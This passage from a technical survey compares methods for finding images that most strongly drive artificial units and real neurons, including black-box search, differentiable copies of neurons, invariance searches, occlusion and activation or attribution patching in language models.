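The first and last factors are vectors, so the product is a single number. If the matrices are 5 × 5, the whole distribution takes about 205,000 numbers to store. The compression works well if the numbers in the code interact in fairly simple ways, which Pospelov and colleagues consider plausible because a network has limited resources for encoding combinations of features.

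In each round, PROTES draws a few codes from the distribution, queries the unit with them and changes the matrices so that the best codes become more probable. One version draws 5 codes and learns from the best 1, and another draws 25 and learns from the best 5. Both split each 64-valued number into several numbers with fewer values, which improved the results.

Pospelov and colleagues tested the method on a spiking version of ResNet-18, trained to sort images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. The baseline was Portfolio, a mixture of CMA-ES and two other methods. The tensor-train searches matched Portfolio's activations or exceeded them by 10% to 20%, and were three to five times faster. The plotted comparison covers only one neuron, in the first spiking layer, over 12,000 queries. Pospelov and colleagues say that the claim that their method outperforms CMA-ES needs closer examination.

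Moving from this network to a recording experiment is a large step. The network received each image unchanged at every time step, so the searches did not have to deal with response noise. Learning from only the best of five responses could work much worse when chance decides which response is best. Changing the type of generator also lowered activations by 5% to 50%, depending on the layer. For some layers, that drop is larger than PROTES's gain over Portfolio.

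Other recent optimisers are also untested on this problem. *An invariant information geometric method for high-dimensional online optimization* (Zhang, Wei and Sui, 2024) introduces SynCMA, an evolution strategy related to CMA-ES. Zhang, Wei and Sui report that it rivals leading Bayesian optimisation methods, which fit a statistical model to past queries and use it to choose the next one. They tested it on simulated robots, rover route planning and artificial functions. An analyst could try SynCMA or PROTES on artificial units with realistic noise before using either in an experiment.

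### How close the search comes to gradient ascent

None of these results shows that stimulus search does as well as backpropagation. Nobody optimised the photographs for the goldfish unit, so beating them by 79% shows that the search found something unusual, but not how much higher the response could go. Beating another black-box optimiser doesn't show that either.

CMA-ES and gradient ascent would be easy to compare directly on an artificial unit. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes the gradient version of these searches, which backpropagates through the unit's network and the generator and moves a 4,096-number code along the gradient. An analyst could start both methods from the same code, with the same unit and generator, and compare the final activations and the compute used.

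The main results of Xiao and Kreiman, of Wang and Ponce's 2022 paper and of Pospelov and colleagues include no such comparison. This is most surprising for the spiking network, because Pospelov and colleagues had trained it with surrogate gradients and could have used the same gradients to find a preferred stimulus. Wang and Ponce's later study of two generators used both evolutionary search and gradient ascent on artificial units, but did so to check its comparison of the generators.

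The published scores put an upper limit on how close the searches came to the maximum response. Wang and Ponce divided each activation by the highest activation any of their searches found, and the true maximum can't be lower than that. A score of 0.703 for noiseless fc8 units therefore means that Cholesky CMA-ES reached at most about 70% of the strongest response available from this generator, on average. With the strongest noise, it reached at most about 33%. These figures show that there is room for improvement, but not how much of it gradient ascent would gain, because gradient ascent might also stop short of the maximum.

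Xiao and Kreiman provide another sign that searches stop early in deep layers. For each unit, they converted the 20 worst, middle or best photographs to codes and started the genetic algorithm from those. In CaffeNet's second layer, the choice made no significant difference. In its output layer, starting from the best photographs instead of the worst raised the final activation by about 0.1 or 0.7 times the response to the best photograph, depending on the conversion method. This suggests that 10,000 queries were not enough to reach the highest peak from every starting point.

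Xiao and Kreiman tested the search on a simple artificial model whose best image they knew in advance, and it essentially recovered that image in most cases. This shows that the search can work on a simple unit, but it is little evidence about a unit deep in a classifier, which may have many separate peaks. When they blended the codes of two images from different searches, units in the deeper layers responded less to the blend than to either image.

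Cardoso and colleagues compared gradient-guided and gradient-free text searches on the same units and found similar results. This result probably doesn't carry over to images. Gradients poorly predict how swapping a word will change a unit's response, whereas an image generator's output changes smoothly with its code, and small steps along the gradient reliably raise the response.

Research on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer, offers only an indirect comparison. Attackers who cannot see inside a classifier also have to rely on queries, and Xiao and Kreiman took their two gradient estimators from that research. But an attack has to keep the alteration tiny and succeeds as soon as the label changes, so the number of queries it needs is a poor guide to how many it takes to find the strongest possible response.

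An analyst can measure the gap between the two methods in an artificial network. A fair test gives both methods the same amount of computation, the same starting codes and the same limit on code length, which keeps either from scoring higher just by raising the contrast. A gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as one evaluation, so 3,000 queries correspond to roughly 1,000 to 1,500 gradient steps. The test needs several starting codes because either method can end on a poor peak.

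A quicker check is to run gradient ascent from the final code of a CMA-ES search. If the response barely rises, the search had already come close to a local peak. If it rises a lot, the analyst needs more queries or a better optimiser. Before an experiment, the analyst should add noise to the responses that CMA-ES receives, at the level expected from the neurons, and leave the gradient exact. The difference between the two methods' final responses then shows how much the missing gradient and the noise together lower the result. This is only a rough forecast for an experiment on a monkey, since artificial units may respond to the generator's images differently from neurons.

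## Training a differentiable copy and using its gradients

When a system cannot be differentiated, an analyst can record its responses to many stimuli and train a network to predict them. This network is a *differentiable copy* of the system, which neuroscientists often call a digital twin. The analyst runs gradient ascent on the copy to generate images, then shows them to the real system. The gradients are exact only for the copy, so this last step tests whether the images also have the intended effect on the original.

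### Recording by day, optimising overnight

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues carried out all four steps in area V1 of five mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 greyscale photographs once and another 100 ten times. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons at once with a microscope that tracks calcium, a marker of firing. Each photograph appeared for half a second, then a blank screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about 90 minutes.

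The researchers trained a convolutional network overnight on 4,477 of the photographs, used 523 to decide when to stop training, and kept the 100 repeated photographs for the final test. The first three layers compute image features that all the neurons share. Each neuron has its own readout, a weighted combination of the features at one location. Sharing the layers makes good use of the data, because every photograph provides thousands of responses for training them. Two small additional networks correct for where the mouse is looking and for its level of arousal.

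Noise limits how well any model can predict single responses. To estimate the limit, Walker and Sinz predicted each response from the average of the other responses to the same photograph. The copy's correlation with the recorded responses was 77.8% of that limit.

They then ran gradient ascent from random noise for 150 neurons in each mouse. At every step, they averaged the gradients of four copies trained from different random weights, filtered out some of the fine detail and blurred the image slightly. Different starting images produced much the same result. On the following days, they found the same neurons again and showed the mice these preferred stimuli alongside several kinds of control image with the same brightness and contrast.

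| Control image | Neurons tested | Preferred stimulus stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same region | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Many of the preferred stimuli contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, and they usually drove the V1 neurons better than striped patches did. A striped patch would be close to ideal if these neurons simply detected oriented edges.

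The results might be less favourable for a typical neuron, because Walker and Sinz selected neurons that responded reliably and that the models predicted well, and among those they preferred the ones for which the copy most outperformed the linear model. They also used the copy to choose the control photographs from 5,000 new ones, so the comparison left out any photograph that excited a neuron strongly if the copy underestimated the response.

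### From single neurons to whole populations

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used network-driven image synthesis on macaque area V4. They first tried to push a single recording site above the highest firing rate that natural images produced, and succeeded for most sites. They also tried to activate one site in a group of 5 to 40 while keeping the rest at baseline, which they achieved only partly for sites with overlapping receptive fields. This second goal is a stricter test of a copy, because the copy must correctly predict which images will keep the other sites at baseline as well as which will excite the target.

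The experimenter can also choose a different target response. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019), Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg backpropagated through a fitted network to find images that should make a V1 neuron fire at a chosen rate. The network, trained only on neural recordings, predicted V1 responses better than features from VGG, a network trained to classify photographs. Another group had found the opposite, though with different images and tuning methods. An analyst with few recordings can try both approaches, since fitting a readout to existing features requires much less data than training all the layers.

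More recent work reuses a copy long after the recording. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) first ran the full loop in mice, again with 5,100 photographs, to study which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. It then applied the analysis to MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with a map of the connections between neurons. This second analysis used a *foundation model* published in 2025, a large model trained on many recordings that researchers can adapt to new neurons. Neurons that tolerated fewer changes formed more connections, and neurons tended to tolerate more changes than the neurons that sent them signals.

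Direct search could not have produced that result, because mapping the connections required slicing the brain, and those neurons can never respond to another image. Nobody can test the copy's predictions on them either, so confidence in the result depends on how well the method worked in the living mice.

### NeuroGen in the human brain

Direct search is also difficult in human brain imaging, because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow over several seconds. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) judged that generating images in response to live measurements would be hard, so they used NeuroGen, which connects BigGAN to a copy of the brain region.

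They built their copies from a public dataset in which eight people had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. For each person and region, they fitted a regression that predicts the region's average response from AlexNet features. They averaged the predictions of the eight models so that they could choose images for people who had never been scanned.

NeuroGen first generated 100 images from each of BigGAN's 1,000 object classes and kept the classes with the highest predicted responses. It then optimised the remaining inputs to the generator within those classes. The first stage alone evaluated 100,000 images, and showing that many in a scanner at three seconds each would take about 83 hours.

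Gu and colleagues showed six new people 480 images aimed at three brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies and words respectively. Some images had the highest predicted responses and others had average ones, and half of each kind were photographs. In all three regions, the images with the highest predictions produced significantly stronger responses than the average ones. This is a fairly easy test, because almost any picture of a face should excite a face region more than an average picture does.

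A harder test is to compare the generated images with the best photographs. The generated images did as well as the photographs in the face and body regions, but worse in the word region. BigGAN produced objects that usually carry text, such as bottles and speedometers, but the text was unreadable. The generator therefore limited the result in the word region, as it can in a direct search.

For a second session, Gu and colleagues fitted a personal model to each participant by reweighting the eight existing models, using only 384 images and responses. They then generated images for each person's face region. These images did not excite that region significantly more than images made for the group or for the other participants, but they did produce stronger responses in some later face regions, which the optimisation had not targeted. Selecting photographs with the personal models brought no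 improvement.

Across participants and regions, more accurate copies were associated with larger differences between the responses to the high-prediction images and the average ones. This correlation may not be causal, since regions with cleaner signals would tend to have both.

### How gradient ascent leaves the training data behind

With f(x) still standing for the real unit's response, write f̂(x) for the copy's. Gradient ascent on the copy maximises

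f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

where e is the copy's error. The ascent can raise f̂ by finding images that excite the unit or images whose response the copy overestimates, and nothing in the procedure separates the two.

A linear unit shows why testing on held-out photographs can miss the problem. Suppose f(x) = w · x, but training produced the copy f̂(x) = (w + u) · x, where u is a pattern of fine detail that is perpendicular to w and hardly occurs in the training photographs. For any ordinary photograph, u · x is close to zero, so the copy predicts held-out responses almost perfectly. But at a fixed contrast, gradient ascent on the copy ends at an image proportional to w + u.

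If u is as long as w, the copy predicts 1.41 times the unit's true maximum, while the unit reaches only 0.71 times that maximum. If u is three times as long as w, the copy predicts 3.16 times the maximum and the unit reaches 0.32 times, a tenth of the prediction. Testing the copy on more held-out photographs would not reveal the error, because they contain as little of u as the training photographs do.

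The precautions that Walker and Sinz took reduce errors of this kind. Blurring and filtering keep the ascent away from fine detail, but the preferred stimulus found for a neuron that really prefers fine detail will then lack it. Averaging four copies removes errors that depend on the random starting weights, but not errors that all four acquire from the same recordings.

An analyst can estimate the problem in advance by testing the copy on a different kind of image. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, did this with models of human visual areas fitted to the same public fMRI dataset. They measured accuracy as a share of the variance that any model could explain. With s for the ratio of signal to noise in a single response and n for the number of responses averaged, that explainable share is

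s² / (s² + 1/n)

They excluded recording locations where s was 0.5 or less. At s = 0.5, with three responses averaged, the formula gives an explainable fraction of 0.43, so a model that explains 30% of the total variance at such a location explains 70% of the explainable variance.

| Area | Explainable variance predicted, photographs | Explainable variance predicted, artificial images |
|---|---|---|
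| V1 | 78% | 61% |
| V2 | 73% | 52% |
| V3 | 65% | 47% |
| V4 | 53% | 39% |

The models lost 22% to 28% of their accuracy on artificial images, depending on the area. Nobody designed those images to exploit the models' errors, so accuracy could be even lower on images produced by gradient ascent.

A safer way to use a copy is to rank a large collection of photographs and show only the best. This needs no gradient and stays close to the training data. In the mouse experiment, the best of 5,000 new photographs, once cropped, often looked very similar to the preferred stimulus. The preferred stimulus produced a significantly stronger response than the photograph in 52 of 150 neurons. In the other 98, either the difference was too small to detect or the photograph produced the stronger response. An analyst who only wants a strong stimulus may therefore gain little from gradient ascent, and should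 at least include the best photographs as controls.

### Content that excites only the copy

Chris Olah raises a related objection in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Optimising an image for a unit itself helps to isolate what causes its response, but optimising an image for a copy of a neuron selects features that raise the copy's response, some of which may have no effect on the neuron.

Showing the finished image to the neuron does not answer this objection. In the linear example, when u is as long as w, half of the image's squared contrast comes from a pattern that does not affect the unit. The image still produces 71% of the maximum response, which could easily be stronger than the response to any photograph. An analyst would conclude that the copy had worked and might then describe the irrelevant pattern as part of what the neuron detects.

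The analyst can find image content that excites only the copy by removing one part of the image and comparing the measured drop in the neuron's response with the drop the copy predicts. If the copy predicts a 30% drop and the neuron's response stays the same, that part excites only the copy. The same kind of edit exposes a generator's contributions.

Such tests need few queries. Suppose a neuron's spike counts follow a Poisson distribution and the full image produces 20 spikes on average. With 20 presentations of each version, a 30% drop is 4.6 times the standard error of the difference. For a neuron that averages only four spikes, it is 2.1 times the standard error, so the analyst would want more presentations.

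The edits only test parts that the analyst thinks of removing, and a cut can create a new edge that itself excites the neuron. The analyst also needs to measure the effect on the real system. Walker and Sinz cropped their preferred stimuli by shrinking the visible region until the copy's response fell below 90% of its original value. That identifies the region that drives the copy, but the neuron might depend on a smaller one.

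This form of Olah's objection does not apply to direct search, because every score comes from the real unit. However, the search's generator can still add irrelevant content.

### Queries, noise and reuse

A copy requires many recordings before it produces anything, but the same recordings serve every unit. Walker and Sinz used 6,000 presentations to fit their copies and 20 to test each preferred stimulus. A direct search takes about 3,000 presentations for one unit in a typical monkey session. For k units, the totals are

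direct search: 3,000k

copy: 6,000 + 20k

Direct search and the copy require the same number of presentations at about two units. For 150 units, direct search would take 450,000 presentations and the copy 9,000. At the pace of the mouse experiment, that is about 112 hours for direct search and a little over two hours for the copy.

This comparison mixes species and recording methods, and it depends on 6,000 presentations being enough to train a good copy. They were enough in the mouse experiment partly because data from thousands of neurons helped train the shared layers. Someone recording from one electrode would need more presentations or features from an existing network. A neuron that hardly responds to any of the photographs also provides little information for training the copy, whereas a direct search can concentrate its queries on the few images that have an effect.

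In a direct search, noise disturbs the ranking of images in every generation. Training a differentiable copy averages the noise over thousands of responses, but some of it remains as errors in the copy's weights. Computing the copy's gradients adds no further noise, but the weight errors are the same at every step of the ascent, so taking more steps does not average them away.

Using a copy also requires the experimenter to find the same neuron again. Walker and Sinz located theirs on later days by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue. When an electrode may have moved by the next day, a direct search that finishes in one session is more practical.

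These experiments do not settle whether a differentiable copy or a direct search finds images that evoke stronger responses. Walker and Sinz compared their preferred stimuli with photographs, striped patches and images from a linear model, and Gu and colleagues compared theirs with photographs. Neither group ran a direct search on the same neurons or people.

A fair comparison would follow the earlier test against gradient ascent, but give both methods the same total number of presentations instead of the same amount of computation. The analyst could first try the comparison on an artificial unit, using a copy fitted to the unit's noisy responses.

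### Combining a copy with direct search

Attackers without access to an image classifier's internals can also try to fool it by training a substitute and using the substitute's gradients, instead of querying the classifier directly. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches for neurons, because a copy allows unlimited queries and direct search avoids extrapolation errors, but they leave this to future work.

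The simplest way to combine the copy with direct search is to start the search from the copy's preferred stimulus. If both steps use the same generator, the analyst can reuse the latent code directly. Good starting images raised the final response mainly for units deep in an artificial network, so the benefit may be largest for the units that are hardest to search. Including some random codes in the first batch protects the search if the copy is badly wrong.

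The copy could also screen candidates during the search. The optimiser might propose 400 codes in each generation, and the experimenter would show only the 40 with the highest predicted responses. This would let the copy's errors affect the search, so a few of the 40 should instead be picked at random from the full 400.

The experimenter can also repeat the loop. Walker and Sinz went through it once and suggest further passes with images close to the preferred stimulus. Retraining on the responses to the first optimised images gives the copy its first data from the region that gradient ascent reached. Images that drive the unit less than the copy predicted are especially useful. In the linear example, the unit responds only weakly to w + u, and retraining on that response would shrink u. Images from a direct search can also be used for retraining. If the experimenter records many neurons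 while searching for a stimulus for one of them, the responses of the others can help train their copies.

Gifford and colleagues combined the methods differently, by running a genetic algorithm on fitted models. They wanted to know what distinguishes human V1 from V4, so they looked for images that drove one area and suppressed the other, drove both, or suppressed both. The search used a generator that makes images from 4,096 numbers, and it evaluated 1,000 images in each of 500 generations. Showing all 500,000 images to a person in a scanner, at four seconds each, would take about 23 days.

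The algorithm ranked each image by both areas' predicted responses until the image moved them far enough in the desired directions. It then ranked the image by PNG file size, with smaller files scoring better. PNG compresses plain or repetitive images well, so ranking by file size removed detail that the predicted responses did not depend on. File size has no useful gradient, so a genetic algorithm is a sensible choice even though the models are differentiable.

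Ten independent searches for each goal produced very similar images. The images for driving V1 and suppressing V4 had a uniform, finely detailed pattern, while those for the reverse had several small, object-like shapes on a plain background. The plain background could partly reflect the preference for small files. But when Gifford and colleagues removed the file-size stage, the images kept the same main features, though they became more complex.

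They tested the models with photographs rather than these generated images. They chose the best photographs for each goal from a collection of 73,000 and showed them to six new people in the scanner. The responses changed as predicted for every goal except one. Photographs chosen to drive V4 and suppress V1 did suppress V1 but did not significantly raise the response of V4. The claim that small shapes on a plain background drive V4 in particular therefore still depends on the model of V4, which was the least accurate of the four in the table above.

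## Answering questions beyond the preferred stimulus

Analysts also use gradients to find which changes a unit tolerates, which parts of an input or of the network produced its response, and how the network would behave with different weights. Queries can replace the gradient for some of these purposes, though they usually take much more computation. For internal parts of the network, the gradient is itself an approximate substitute for direct measurement, which gives the exact answer.

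### Mapping responses around a peak

The gradient is zero at a peak, so an analyst relies on second derivatives to study the response around it. In the doctoral dissertation *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) computed them for five units in each layer of AlexNet. After a search found a peak, Wang used automatic differentiation to extract the 2,000 directions in the generator's latent code along which the response curved most. The curvature fell off steeply after the leading directions in the first layer but much more slowly in the last three, which suggests that units in those three layers depend on many more features of the image.

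Without the network's equations, the analyst has to measure responses to stimuli near the preferred one. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) did this for neurons from V1 to inferotemporal cortex. According to the dissertation, they took the three main directions in which the code had moved during a search and drew a sphere in that three-dimensional space. They showed 101 images, spaced 18° apart, from the half of the sphere around the preferred stimulus.

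The response varied significantly across these images in 104 of 110 experiments. A smooth, bell-shaped function explained a median of 72% of the variance, and no model could have explained more than about 88% because of noise in the responses. Most of the peaks were fairly round, so the response fell at a similar rate whichever way the image changed.

One pass through 101 images takes about 25 seconds at four images per second, so an analyst can easily repeat it. However, the map covers only a two-dimensional surface in the 4,096-dimensional code space, which Wang picked because the search had moved through it. A round peak on that surface is little evidence of the peak's shape in other directions. In the AlexNet units, the curvatures at a single peak differed by four to nine orders of magnitude, partly because moving the code in many directions barely changes the image.

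The choice of test images also affects how much change a neuron appears to tolerate. Wang plotted each neuron's response against the distance from the best image of the same type, using a measure of visual similarity based on artificial networks. After correction for peak height, the curves were more than twice as wide for generated images as for striped patches (0.37 against 0.15), so testing only stripes would have made the neurons seem much less tolerant.

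When Wang and Ponce later checked whether their BigGAN searches had reached a peak, they sampled more directions and adjusted the steps so that each direction changed the image by a similar amount. Across 55 experiments, 445 of 1,088 directions affected the response significantly. The share was 52% after searches that had raised firing strongly and 24% after weaker searches. The other 643 directions should not be treated as invariances, because a weak response leaves little room for a measurable drop, and many of them may seem flat only because the starting point was poor.

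Showing that a neuron tolerates a change takes many presentations. Suppose a neuron produces 20 spikes at its peak, with Poisson noise. To detect a 10% drop at three standard errors, the analyst needs about 86 presentations of each image. Testing one image on either side of the peak in each of 500 directions would take 86,000 presentations, or six hours. Testing all 4,096 directions would take 49 hours and still not show how the neuron responds when two directions change together.

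### Searching for invariances

An analyst who only wants examples of what a unit tolerates can search for them directly. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, describe a method for this called *Stretch-and-Squeeze*. It starts from a reference image x*, usually the unit's preferred stimulus, and calculates two numbers for every candidate image x:

D(x) = |x − x*|, the distance from the reference image

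R(x) = |f(x) − f(x*)|, the change in the unit's response

An *invariant image* looks very different from the reference (large D) but produces nearly the same response (small R). An *adversarial image* stays close to the reference (small D) but changes the response a lot (large R).

Stretch-and-Squeeze uses *Pareto ranking*, which keeps the two numbers separate. Adding them into one score would require the analyst to decide how much distance is worth how much response. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose the goal is invariance, and image A has a distance of 100 and changes the response by 10%, B has a distance of 150 and a change of 20%, and C has a distance of 90 and a change of 15%. A beats C on both goals, but neither A nor B beats the other. A and B therefore form the top group, or *front*, and C goes into the next one.

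Within each front, the invariance search ranks images by how well they preserve the response, because Tausani and colleagues found this goal harder to reach, while the adversarial search orders images at random to keep the candidates varied. CMA-ES then updates its distribution of latent codes from the top 30%. Both searches use the same 4,096-number texture generator as the monkey experiments.

They tested the method on 77 output units of a ResNet50 image classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes. For each unit, they ran ten searches of each kind with distance measured in pixels.

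| | Average drop in response | Average distance from the preferred stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant images | 34% | 271 |
| Adversarial images | 111% | 72 |

Each image has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two images is 388. A distance of 271 corresponds to changing every pixel value by 70% of its range, and a distance of 72 to changing it by 19%. The 111% drop means the response became negative, which is possible for an artificial output unit but not for a firing rate.

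A 34% loss of response is a loose kind of invariance, though most of the invariant images still activated their unit more strongly than 99.9% of natural images did. They were also further from the preferred stimulus than any rotated, shifted or resized version of it that Tausani and colleagues tried, and lowered the response less than the most extreme of those versions. The 34% figure also depends on which one image they analysed from each search's final front, because another might have kept more of the response while being closer to the preferred stimulus.

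The search needs both goals. When it only maximised distance, the images changed a great deal, but the response stayed near its low starting level. When it only preserved the response, the images ended up no further from the reference than the random starting images.

Each search shows 50 images per round for up to 500 rounds, or 25,000 queries. A full-length search takes two minutes on a workstation but would take about 1.7 hours with a monkey viewing four images per second, and a session of 3,000 presentations would allow only 60 rounds. Describing a whole set of invariant images takes far more queries. For one unit, Tausani and colleagues collected 500 invariant images and estimated that the set had between 10 and 30 dimensions. With a monkey, 500 full-length searches would take 36 days at the same rate.

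### Stretching an internal representation

Tausani and colleagues measured the distance D in pixels and also as the difference in activity across a middle or late layer of the network. Stretching D in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching it in the middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching it in the late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. An analyst can thus ask which abstract changes a unit ignores, but only by recording from an earlier stage of processing at the same time as the unit.

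In a brain, those recordings would cover only a small fraction of the neurons, so the researchers repeated the searches with 1,000 or 100 randomly chosen units from the layer. These samples are 0.5% and 0.05% of the middle layer's 200,704 units, and 4% and 0.4% of the late layer's 25,088. The resulting images showed the same kinds of change as with the full layer, and their distances from the preferred stimulus were similar at every stage of the network.

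The result is encouraging, but the simulation was easier than an experiment would be. The recorded units had no noise and came from all over the layer, whereas an electrode array samples neurons in one or a few small patches of cortex. Nobody has yet reported using the method in a brain. Tausani and colleagues say that variable responses and short recordings are still problems to solve.

Invariant images can reveal differences between a network and human perception that preferred stimuli do not show. In one test, 25 people recognised the robust network's preferred stimuli about as accurately as natural photographs. That result alone would suggest that the network recognises objects much as people do. But its invariant images became harder for people to recognise as the stretching moved to deeper layers, so the network also treats some images as equivalent when people do not.

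An analyst with access to gradients can pursue the same two goals by gradient ascent, as other groups have done using copies of neurons in mouse V1. Without gradients, the search depends on the texture generator, which rarely produces the faint, noise-like patterns that can fool a classifier. Failing to find an adversarial image with this method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### Finding the parts of an input that matter

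A saliency map takes one backward pass and gives a value for every pixel. The simplest substitute is *occlusion*, in which the analyst covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the drop in response. A 224 × 224 image divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the test needs 197 images, including the uncovered one. Showing each image 20 times takes 3,940 presentations, or about 16 minutes at four per second.

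Saliency measures the effect of an infinitesimal change in a pixel, while occlusion measures the effect of removing a whole patch, which is usually closer to what the analyst wants to know. Covering a patch can add edges to the image, so the analyst should repeat the test with a blurred patch to see which results depend on the cover.

Noise is a serious problem if several patches share the response. Suppose ten patches each contribute two spikes to a total of 20, with Poisson noise. Covering one of them lowers the average from 20 to 18, a drop of only 1.5 standard errors after 20 presentations of each image. With 196 patches, four or five irrelevant ones would show a drop of more than two standard errors by chance.

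*Random masking* uses the same presentations more efficiently. Each image hides a random half of the patches, and the estimated effect of a patch is

(average response when it is visible) − (average response when it is hidden)

Every presentation now provides information about all 196 patches, just as changing all pixels randomly gave a better gradient estimate than changing one at a time. In the example, the estimated effect of each relevant patch is about 14 standard errors after 3,940 presentations.

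That example assumes that the patches' effects add up. If the unit responds only when all ten patches are visible, a random mask that hides half the image leaves them all visible once in 1,024 presentations, so the analyst would see about four responses in the whole experiment. Occlusion works very well for such a unit, because covering any one patch eliminates the response. Random masks that hide only a tenth of the image are a reasonable compromise, since they leave all ten patches visible 35% of the time.

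Random masking works better than occlusion or saliency when either of two patches is enough for a full response. Occlusion misses both patches because covering only one makes no difference, and saliency misses them because the unit is already at its maximum, so the gradient is zero for both. With random masks that hide half the image, the unit always responds when a given one of the two patches is visible and half the time when it is hidden, so both patches show a clear effect. An analyst who does not know how a unit combines its inputs should therefore try more than one masking rate.

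An analyst can also show a fragment of the image alone. This tests whether the fragment is enough to make the unit respond, whereas removing it tests whether it is necessary. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that used fragments this way on neurons that respond most strongly to pictures of bodies, and found that many of them respond to a local part of a body.

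### Borrowing another network's features

Wang and Ponce mapped important image regions without presenting any more images, using the responses they had already collected during a search. They passed the search's images through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer represents each image on a grid of 13 × 13 locations. For each location, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the neuron's response from AlexNet's activity there. The map shows how much of the variance in the neuron's response each location explains.

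Such a map describes a set of images rather than a single photograph, and it shows only correlations. The parts of an image change together during a search, so an irrelevant part that became more common as the response rose can look as important as the part that caused the rise. The two generators' maps for the same site also resembled each other only weakly, with a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites.

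Lappe and colleagues wanted to know why recording sites that prefer bodies sometimes respond to objects, so they fitted a model to each site and backpropagated through it. They showed monkeys 475 pictures of an animated macaque and trained a regression to predict each site's response from the features of a ResNet50. They then used the models to pick objects from a collection of 6,857 and recorded the responses to those objects. The predictions correlated with the measured responses, although the training pictures had included only the macaque.

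To make a map, they first found the macaque picture whose features best matched the object's, counting only the features that the model used for that site. They then weighted each feature by its activity in both pictures and by the square of its weight in the regression. This weighting prevents the map from highlighting pixels that would strengthen a feature absent from the image, as an ordinary saliency map can. The highlighted parts of the objects often resembled parts of a macaque's body.

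This method can produce maps for many sites and objects at once, but the maps come from the model's gradient, so they need the same removal test on the real neuron as images from any copy. The test compares the full image with one that hides the highlighted region and one that hides an equally large dark region. Showing each of the three images 20 times takes 60 presentations, far fewer than occluding every patch.

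### Patching internal parts

To find out which internal parts of a language model matter for its output, researchers use *activation patching*. It compares two similar prompts, such as "The key on the table" and "The keys on the table". The score M could be how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are" as the next word. The analyst runs the model on both prompts and stores the activity of its components, such as its neurons. The analyst then runs the singular prompt again, but replaces one component's activity a with its activity a′ from the plural prompt and lets the model recompute everything that follows. The effect of the component is

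Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

If the preference for "is" collapses, the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Each component needs its own run, so testing 10,000 components takes about 10,000 forward passes for each pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with the gradient:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

According to *AtP* (2024), attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components. If computing a gradient takes two to three times as much work as one forward pass, activation patching takes roughly 2,500 to 3,300 times as much computation as attribution patching here. The gap grows with model size, and the largest models can have billions of components. The computation for both methods grows in proportion to the number of prompt pairs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*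 (2025) points out, but only activation patching's computation is also multiplied by the number of components.

Activation patching needs no derivatives and measures the effect of a replacement exactly. Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly between a and a′, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the score M is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and patching moves a from 6 to −6. The score falls by 0.995, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.03 because the slope at a = 6 is 0.0025.

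Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, can saturate in the same way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight α becomes large only when the underlying score changes by about log(1/α). A weight of 0.001 requires a change of about 6.9, and the slope at the starting point barely reflects this possible increase.

Using more derivatives reduces the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides the error into a quadratic term and a remainder. The quadratic term usually dominates, and the analyst can compute it with one extra second-derivative calculation. In the sigmoid example, adding this term raises the predicted fall from 0.03 to only 0.21, because the change is so large. Another correction, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient at several points between a and a′. With enough points it recovers the full 0.995,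 and *SAGE* (2024) notes that integrated gradients has improved the approximation in practice.

The approximation works better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, their results correlated at 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative. Approximate effects can still be good enough for some purposes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports in its title that the method identified the connections in a circuit better than an established search based on activation patching.

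A sensible analyst therefore runs attribution patching on everything and checks some of the results exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied which results to check. In Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, they checked the neurons with the largest estimated effects and counted how many checks were needed to bring the total error in a layer down to 1% of the total effect. It took 32 checks for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for a task about tracking names and 5,664 for one about recalling facts.

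Zhang and colleagues also found that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. Their method measures a small sample of components, chosen to include both small and large estimates, and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the rest of its 256 measurements per layer on the components with the largest estimates. For Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

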